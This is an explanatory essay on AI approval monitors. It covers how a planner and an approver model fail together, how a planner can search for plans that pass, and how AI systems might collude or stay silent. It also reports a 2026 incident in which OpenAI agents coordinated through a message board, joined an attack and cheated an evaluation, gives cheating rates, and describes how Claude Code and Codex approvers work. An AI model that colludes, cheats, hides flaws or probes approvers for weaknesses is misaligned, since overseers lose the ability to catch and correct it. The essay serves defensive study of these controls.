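Two systems can also err together without sharing any particular belief, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 10% of tasks are hard. The planner proposes harm in 5.5% of hard tasks and 0.5% of easy ones, and the approver errs in 55% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones. Their overall error rates are again 1% and 10%. If their failures are independent within each group, they fail together on about 0.33% of tasks, more than three times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. Nearly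 all of these joint failures are on hard tasks.

Long before language models, engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. According to the survey *Modeling software design diversity*, this did improve reliability, but the assumption that the versions would fail independently was untenable. Engineers therefore have to assess how dependent the versions are, which is hard. Building an approver separately from the planner likewise doesn't prove that the two are independent. Giving the approver information the planner lacked, such as the result of a field-by-field comparison, helps more because it can make a hard task easy.

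Models can also fail together because they share an aim, and the approver may then allow a plan it understands is harmful. Suppose developers reward both the planner and the approver for finished jobs, and both come to value finishing above everything else. The planner proposes skipping a slow safety check to finish sooner, and the approver allows it for the same reason. Neither needs to know anything about the other. Making the approver more capable or giving it more information wouldn't help.

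Training the two systems with different methods might help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't provide a value for r.

Testing also reveals less about shared aims than about honest mistakes, which turn up throughout a large set of test tasks. Two systems that give too much priority to finishing might behave well on every task with a generous deadline, then fail together on the first urgent one. If the test set contains no urgent tasks, the measured correlation between their failures could be close to zero.

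Collusion requires the approver to intend to help the planner, not just to pursue an aim they share. Even two systems with different aims might have reason to collude. Limiting communication between the planner and approver could prevent some collusion, but it has no effect on two systems that already have the same aim.

### A planner that searches for approval

The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated to the approver's weaknesses. A planner that looks for plans the approver will accept breaks that assumption, because it tends to find bad plans that the approver mistakenly accepts.

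Suppose the planner may revise a harmful plan after each refusal, and each version has an independent 10% chance of being approved. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten versions and 88% for twenty. The true figures could be lower because real versions of a plan resemble one another, or higher if the planner learns from each refusal. When the planner can retry, a miss rate measured on single plans no longer describes the risk, and the joint failure rate can rise towards p₁, the rate with no approver.

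Even without a misaligned planner, a bad plan can get past the approver if the planner keeps trying until something passes, or if software generates many plans and keeps those the approver accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when automatic tests checked programs written by language models, the share of faulty programs among those that passed grew with the number of attempts. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later successes came mostly from hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

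A checker's mistakes also tend to cluster, which makes them easier to find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined the programs that grade AI answers during training. Each bug in a grader let through a recognisable family of wrong answers. Both a simple search and a small learning system found these families and produced answers that scored highly but were rarely correct.

Asking the approver several times and taking a majority vote is a poor defence, because repeated checks of the same plan aren't independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that more votes make the result worse when most wrong answers fool most judges. For example, a harmful plan that passes a single check 60% of the time will pass a majority vote of five checks 68% of the time. Voting helps against a plan that usually fails a single check, but a planner that searches tends to end up with plans that usually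 pass.

Choosing an approver that is unlike the planner doesn't help much either if the planner can try many plans. A fixed rule that only compares record counts is nothing like a language model, and their errors on ordinary plans might be almost uncorrelated. But a planner that tries enough ways of moving the database will still find one that keeps the counts equal and scrambles the addresses. Yang found much less overlap between a set of rules and an AI judge than between two AI judges, but warns that the result comes from a fixed list of actions and offers no assurance against anyone who designs an action to get past both.

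## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The formula for joint failure needs a value for the error correlation, which developers can only get by testing. Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer follows the majority. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

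Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

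Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

An approver could be right almost all the time and still fail on every input where the proposer fails. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on 936, including all 323. Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time overall. Comparing the two programs' outputs might still have exposed some of the shared failures, because two programs can give different wrong answers to the same input.

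About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. The second explanation is worrying for AI, since developers test their models heavily before release.

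The experiment covered one small problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. They had concluded that extra versions might add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that extra versions were useless.

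### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
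|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models should share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce, because the writers of such questions include wrong answers that look right. The overlap still matters for an approver that checks a plan by working out its own answer and comparing. The two answers would differ, and so raise an alarm, on only 40% of the Helm questions that both models got wrong.

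These percentages describe what happens once both models are wrong, so they can't go into the joint-failure formula. The error correlation describes how often both are wrong on the same question. It is more useful for an approver that can only allow or deny, because that approver has just one way to be wrong about a harmful plan.

Models shared more wrong answers when they had the same developer or the same architecture (the basic design of the network). More accurate models also shared more, even when from different developers. In Kim and colleagues' regression, an average pair of models from different developers gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the Helm questions that both get wrong. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The increase is smaller on Hugging Face, from roughly 40% to 45%.

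Part of this rise could come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and the study will count their agreement as a shared mistake. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they may still fail together less often. But a company can't assume that the two best models on the market will make different mistakes.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

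When one model's answers were used to grade the others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

### How much a panel of judges adds

If one approver may share the planner's mistakes, a developer might use several and take a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

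The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's error has variance v, and every pair of judges has error correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average for n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

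**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Kohli's panel of nine judges has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18, effective votes. With the same correlation, five judges would have 1.95 effective votes and a hundred would have 2.52. No panel with that correlation could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

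Some of these apparent errors may not be mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so nine models that contradict the majority might share a mistake or might read the sentences more strictly than most people do. The panel also included models as old as GPT-4o, and newer models could share more errors or fewer.

Majority voting is also a poor model of a three-role design, because the approver in that design has a veto. If several approvers each have a veto, a harmful plan runs only when all of them miss it. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about 29 of the 319 items on which they agreed unanimously, whereas the majority was wrong on 280 items. However, requiring unanimity would also have rejected about 430 items that the majority got right. Approvers whose errors are correlated can therefore still lower the miss rate, but they may have to block a lot of harmless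 work to do so.

A larger panel at Amazon did outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three different prompts each, creating 21 judges to check whether descriptions of 12,726 products supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)). The majority vote was correct 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

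This comparison somewhat favours the panel. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because the panel's majority agreed with it. A judge that correctly disagreed with the majority on one of these products would have been marked wrong. An expert's audit of 400 such products implies that the panel was wrongly marked correct on about 2% of all the products, so its true lead is probably less than three points and could in principle be zero.

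Even so, the result is a good reason not to conclude from "two effective votes" that seven of the nine judges are useless. Effective votes measure how much of the random error a panel averages out. They don't show whether the panel will beat its best member, which also depends on how accurate each judge is and which cases it gets wrong. Amazon's task may have suited a panel better because the answer was usually in the product description.

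### Does a different developer help?

In Amazon's test, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same model and 0.34 between judges built on different models. This suggests a company should take its planner and approver from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this would help, using 15 models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

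Pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate.

The joint-failure formula shows why the benefit was so small. The table splits the rate into the part that would remain if errors were independent and the part that correlation adds. It covers only the three families with more than one model, which makes the comparison fairer.

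| Pair | If errors were independent | Added by correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced only the part that correlation adds, and only by about a fifth. The other part depends on the models' accuracy. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

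Using models from different developers could help more when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the planner proposes harm in 1% of tasks, the approver errs in 10%, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of about 0.4%. Correlation accounts for three quarters of that rate. Reducing the correlation by the same proportion as in Gorbett and colleagues' test, to about 0.072, would lower joint failures by a fifth, to about 0.32%, compared with a reduction of less than a tenth in their test. That improvement is worthwhile, but fully independent systems would fail together in only 0.1% of tasks.

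Accuracy made a bigger difference. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The models made fewer errors, but those errors were no less correlated. Even with probes, a second model disagreed with only about two fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes. All the models judged fixed claims, however, and an approver that reads a planner's own arguments might share more of the planner's errors.

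### Why the mistakes overlap

Most large models learn from much of the same public text. If many online guides treat equal record counts as proof that a database copy succeeded, models from several developers could all learn the same mistake. Developers also use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, and most use similar network designs.

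In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) proposes the same causes for the overlap he found in forecasts. He asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure is not comparable with the correlations above, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If an event surprises everyone, all the gaps are large, even when the forecasts were sensible.

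He found that across five subject areas, the models' biases closely resembled those that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT existed. We would expect this if the models had picked up the biases from human writing, but five areas are too few to be sure.

Another likely cause is training on other models' outputs. A developer can have a strong model answer millions of questions and train a new model to imitate the answers. The new model then learns the strong model's mistakes too. None of the studies above measured how much overlap this causes, and developers seldom publish their training data in full, so a customer usually can't rule this out as a cause.

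Two models would still make some of the same mistakes even if they had nothing in common. Knight and Leveson's students shared no training data in this sense, but they still made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of Kohli's result, though. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. But an item that is easy for people may be hard for models, so this grouping could have missed some of the difficulty the judges shared.

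### Shared aims are a separate problem

All of these studies measured mistakes about facts, language or forecasts, so they can't show whether two models share an unintended aim. The closest evidence on aims comes from tests of cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

The security company Gray Swan published such a test in December 2026. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table also includes figures for four more models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic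 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

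The three Google models differ greatly, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion from its own tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks cheating depends substantially on the details of training, not just on how capable the model is.

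Two models with different cheating rates do not necessarily fail independently. Suppose two models each cheat in 8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Each model might always cheat in two scenarios and never in the other 23. If those two scenarios are the same for both models, they cheat together in 8% of cases. If the models have neither scenario in common, they never cheat in the same case. The published rates would be identical either way, so distinguishing the two situations requires results for each scenario.

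The rates do limit how often two models can both cheat, since that can't exceed the rate of the more honest model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon could both cheat in at most 4.1% of cases, compared with about 0.3% if their cheating were independent. Pairing either of them with GPT-6.2 Astra lowers the maximum to 0.8%, at least on tasks like Gray Swan's.

Even results for each scenario would not quite tell a developer whether a model would refuse another model's shortcut. How often a model cheats may not predict how strictly it judges another model's cheating. AISI's tests still give some reason for concern. Every model it tested attempted to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, and an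 approver with the same misunderstanding would have no reason to block the action.

Cheating rates can also change once models see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's work had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The agents did similar work, so the experiments don't show that an approver would become more lenient, but rates measured on single agents can badly underestimate how often several will misbehave together. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping rejected proposals out of the records that other planners read.

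### Other ways to make failures more independent

Giving a second approver a different prompt is easy but doesn't help much. In Amazon's test, a single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average. Three prompts on one model raised this to 89.9%, while one prompt on each of three models raised it to 91.8%.

Changing what the approvers read is more promising. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that approvers are less likely to fail together when they read separate sources of evidence. Accounting clerks have long checked invoices in the same way, comparing each one with the original order and the warehouse's record of what arrived before paying it. A second clerk who read only the same invoice would help much less, even if the two clerks were very different.

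In the database example, three approvers might all read the planner's statement that the copy is complete. If the statement is wrong, using models from three developers may not help. It would be better for one approver to read the plan, another to read the executor's field-by-field comparison, and a third to look up which systems still use the old copy. The third check might have caught the mistake at PocketOS, where an agent assumed that a storage volume belonged only to the test environment.

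Better evidence for the approver can reduce joint failures more than any plausible change of developer would. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, joint failures occurred in about 0.33% of all tasks. If better evidence cut the approver's miss rate on hard tasks from 55% to the 5% it had on easy ones, joint failures would fall to 0.05%.

The sources have to be separate, though, because two reports that draw on the same faulty export will contain the same error. Evidence also does little to guard against models that share the same aims. A fixed rule that forbids deletion while any mismatch remains would be a better safeguard, since a rule has no aims.

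Knight and Leveson recommended looking for shared weaknesses directly, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate development will remove them. For AI approvers, this means collecting the harmful plans that a particular planner produces and measuring how many a particular approver misses. Gorbett and colleagues likewise advise developers to measure accuracy and shared error on realistic cases before choosing a pair.

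They also devised a partial test for when nobody knows the right answer. A developer asks both models whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this on the same pair, they share an error. The test can't find cases where both models are wrong but consistent. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the test could confirm only 2% to 11%.

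Testing becomes impractical when the failures that matter are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this argument for NASA about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If a developer runs n random tests and sees no joint failure, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a planner and an approver fail together less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tests that represent the real work, with no joint failures.

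## Could the models cooperate instead of checking one another?

A planner and an approver that make different mistakes can still fail together if the approver knowingly allows a harmful plan. Better evidence may correct an approver that shares the planner's mistake, but a colluding approver already knows the plan is harmful. Showing it a field-by-field comparison of the two databases would only help it judge which flaws people are likely to notice.

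The error correlation that developers measure on ordinary tasks gives little warning of collusion. Suppose an approver mistakenly passes 10% of harmful plans, independently of the planner's errors, so that about 100 of 1,000 harmful plans run. Now add a 5% chance that the two models collude. If collusion would let every plan through, the expected share that runs rises only to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. But this is an average, and a company would see either about 100 plans run or, if the models colluded, as many as they let through.

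A colluding approver might also block minor harmful plans to keep people's trust and allow only the few that matter most to it. Tests that use harmful plans written by people could easily miss this, because the approver would have no planner to collude with.

### What makes collusion easier

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude and six opposite conditions that make it harder. Drexler first published all twelve in his 2019 report. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a very capable and entirely selfish system. The last column shows how his conditions apply to a design with one planner, one approver and one executor.

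| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Typical three-role design |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Two or three |
| Partial collusion is enough | One refusal ruins it | The approver can block a plan, but it is often the only system that can |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Often copies of one model, or models with similar training |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few narrow channels | The planner has to send the approver its plan |
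| Repeated dealings, visible choices | Single decisions, little visibility | Depends on whether the approver remembers earlier plans |
| Every system knows all this | Systems lack that knowledge | Models may know such designs from their training text |

If the executor is ordinary software, collusion requires only the planner and one approver. Adding approvers helps if each can block the plan alone. Suppose each approver independently has a 50% chance of going along with a harmful plan. Three approvers would then let it through 12.5% of the time, and ten about 0.1% of the time. If three approvers decide by majority vote instead, only two have to go along, and the chance returns to 50%. The chance is also 50% with ten approvers if they are copies of one model that decide alike. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a design has to treat several copies as a single source of information.

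The planner and approver have to communicate somehow, because the approver needs something to judge. Fokou withholds the planner's conversation from the approver, which leaves less room for persuasion or a hidden message. But an approver that sees less may also make more honest mistakes, as when Fokou's let through three ambiguous attacks.

Repeated dealings matter because they let systems return favours. Suppose the roles rotate, so that today's approver is tomorrow's planner. Staying silent is worth 3 to the approver each time, as long as the other system does the same for it. Reporting the other system is worth 5 once, but only 1 in each later dealing, because the favours stop. If p is the chance of another dealing after each one, silence pays when

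**3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p)**

which means when p is at least one half. With a fresh approver for every plan, p is zero and reporting pays better. Herd's proposal, which starts a new copy of the model for each review, has this advantage even though the copies are as similar as two systems can be.

Developers can also make it harder for an approver to tell what situation it is in. If they mix planted harmful plans with real ones, an approver can't be sure that allowing a harmful plan will help another model. Drexler suggests restarting a system many times from a saved state and varying what it sees, to see when its behaviour changes. Both methods depend on the approver not recognising the test.

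### Collusion without messages

Yudkowsky doubts that any arrangement in which models check one another would keep working if the models were much more capable than people. He thinks they could cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could estimate how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they can't predict the models well enough to take part.

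Giving the systems different aims wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose control of a data centre is worth 1 to both a planner and an approver. If the approver reports the planner, people keep control and both systems get 0. If the two collude and then toss a coin for control, each has an even chance of winning, so colluding is worth 0.5 to each. To remove the approver's reason to collude, the planner's winning would have to be worth −1 to the approver, which would make colluding worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Yudkowsky thinks that current training methods are far too imprecise to produce two systems with exactly opposite aims.

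Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that an example of one that fails doesn't refute this. His logic is right, but a developer still has to pick an arrangement, and knowing that a good one exists doesn't help much in finding it.

Dalrymple's position seems the most useful for judging a three-role design. He finds Drexler's argument convincing, but thinks preventing collusion takes careful design and large groups of systems. For two unconstrained systems playing against each other, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects collusion to become almost certain as they approach superintelligence. A planner facing a single AI approver is close to that case. Fixed rules and a narrow channel bring the design somewhat closer to Drexler's case, and a fixed rule can't be persuaded to collude.

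### Approvers that gain by staying silent

An approver may also keep quiet for its own reasons, without any bargain. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* raises the possibility that AI auditors could best achieve their own unintended aims by not warning people about the most serious problems they find. For example, an approver that wants more freedom might withhold a warning about the planner because it expects the warning to bring stricter limits on every AI system in the company. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, lists how such checks and balances would play out as one of the uncertainties that matter most to whether developers avoid misaligned AI.

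His remedy begins with the specialised critics described earlier, which developers reward only for exposing flaws. A general-purpose system with an unintended aim might find a security weakness that is useless today and save it until it has found several others and a good moment to use them. A specialised critic has much less reason to hold back a flaw, because it performs terribly if it reports nothing.

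Rivals strengthen this incentive. Suppose an approver gains 1 by reporting a flaw, but would eventually gain 10 by hiding it if nobody else reports it. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of reporting the flaw, hiding it is worth 10 × 0.5ⁿ on average with n rivals. With three rivals that is 1.25, so the approver still does better to stay silent. With four it is about 0.6, so the approver does better to report. If the hidden flaw were worth 1,000, it would take ten rivals to make reporting the better choice. The usual three-role design has no rivals, and rivals that are copies of the approver may all stay silent when it does.

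Karnofsky therefore wants the systems to differ enough that none can confidently predict another. He would include some that are deliberately limited, even if this makes them less capable. For instance, a system whose aims extend only a few hours ahead gains little by hiding a flaw so that it can be exploited next year. A powerful planner would then have to deceive or win over several systems with different weaknesses.

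Developers can reward an approver for exposing flaws, but they don't choose what it comes to value as a result. It might learn to value exposing flaws, or it might learn to value high scores and expose flaws only while somebody is scoring it. Developers also have to penalise false denials, which they can do only when they can tell that a denial was false.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

Drexler argues that developers will create most of the protective conditions for reasons unrelated to collusion. They use several different systems to get better proposals and varied critics to catch bad ones, which gives the systems opposed objectives. They limit the connections between parts so that a fault in one doesn't spread. They run fixed models on a series of separate problems to get stable results, and give each system only the information its task requires.

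Jing's and Fokou's designs fit parts of this description. Large groups of agents in 2026 can be very different from it, as OpenAI discovered in July. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation. Many were copies of the same model, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared some infrastructure, and roughly 1,200 of them used it to set up a message board.

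*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most seem to have joined to learn how the evaluation scored them so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way because of an unintended flaw in the evaluation.

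Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Agents running on two different models therefore cooperated, but both models came from OpenAI.

Almost every condition on Drexler's list favoured collusion. The agents were similar, communicated freely and interacted repeatedly. The message board also served as a shared memory. Its messages survived resets that wiped an agent's own recent memory, and one agent with little budget left passed its notes to another with the same task. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it replaced the infrastructure days before, but agents were communicating again within a day of the relaunch.

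The number of agents was the only condition that should have hindered the attack, but it didn't because the attack didn't need all of them. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but it had no power to stop the others. Having many systems protects against collusion only when any one of them can veto the action.

Individual scoring didn't turn the agents into rivals either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the information would help the other agents. This suggests that separate rewards may not stop systems from cooperating, but it doesn't test Karnofsky's remedy, since no agent stood to gain by exposing another. Rodriguez (2026) notes, from OpenAI's own account, that the company had also trained the internal model to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

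The agents did sometimes check one another. One proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to private data, and asked the others to consent or object. A second agent vetoed the email as improper contact with a real person, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Jing and Fokou both treat a person's silence as a refusal, a rule that would have stopped that step.

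No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. The reasons they found for not reporting were mostly that it wasn't the agent's task or that the agent saw no easy way to do it. An approver has the task of reporting and a channel for it, so it might well behave differently. The incident shows that similar agents with a common goal can cooperate against their developer's instructions. But nobody had given these agents opposed roles, so the incident doesn't establish whether separate models would cooperate when one is assigned to stop the other. Researchers have also observed models shielding one another in experiments.

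The nearest thing to an AI auditor in this case was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which the investigators used afterwards to analyse the material because there was too much for people to read. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one instance, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved it.

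Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol was lying but couldn't rule it out. They worried that reading about so much cooperation might have made Sol more inclined to cooperate too. A company that finds its approver too lenient would face the same uncertainty, because it may not be able to tell from the verdicts alone whether the approver misunderstood the plans or meant to help the proposer.

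## How well do AI approvers work in practice?

Most of the evidence on AI approvers comes from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each can have an AI model, instead of a person, approve its riskier commands. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review. Both companies have published error rates, though mostly from their own tests.

Anthropic built these approvers partly because people had stopped paying attention to approval requests. Users accepted 93% of them, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by its own agents includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. It tuned auto mode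 to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, and says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code decides whether an action may run by first checking any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular commands. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the approver, including most commands to the operating system. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any user rules that let the agent run any program, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage run without the approver's review.

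The approver is a Claude model that first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run. If the model blocks an action, it reviews the same information again and reasons in writing before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first check, so the model rarely has to reason at length.

In Claude Code, the approver sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, which may contain instructions planted by an outsider. When Anthropic left both in, the approver was worse at catching overeager actions. The miss rate was lowest when the approver saw only the tool calls, but without the users'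 messages it blocked actions they had plainly requested.

This leaves the approver short of information, as in Fokou's design. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts from sources other than the agent. When a command might discard unfinished work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and tells the approver. If the approver can't work out which folder a command would delete, it blocks the command until the user or the agent gives the exact location.

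A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the job. In most sessions it now receives a fixed phrase instead of an explanation, which also gives it less help in rewording a bad request. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without approval. The agent needs approval only for an action that crosses the sandbox's boundary, such as connecting to a website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex sends each approval request to a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run.

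OpenAI's approver sees more than Anthropic's. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. The extra context should reduce honest mistakes, but it exposes the approver to the agent's arguments and to anything an outsider has planted in a file. Anthropic's test supports withholding this material, although the result might not hold for OpenAI's models.

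When the approver denies a request, it gives the agent its reasons. Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result another way, and to either find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The user can overrule a denial with something close to a bound approval, which covers only that exact action and allows one retry. The approver checks the retry too.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
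|---|---|---|
| Runs without AI review | Reading files and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Approver | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden from the approver | Visible, except for hidden reasoning |
| Results of tool calls | Hidden, apart from a few added facts | Visible where relevant |
| Denials before the agent has to stop or ask | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

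### One agent still plans and acts

Both products have a separate approver, but in each a single agent plans the work and issues every command, so neither is a full three-role design. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI separated the approver because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task. That agent may therefore treat a request for approval as an obstacle, while a separate approver has no task to finish.

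A reviewed action can cause harm only if both the agent and the approver fail, but when an action skips review, the agent's failure is enough. Codex's approver doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's doesn't review ordinary edits to project files. An agent could therefore write a serious flaw into a program without any AI approver checking the change. Anthropic points out that people can review such edits later through version control, which records changes to the code.

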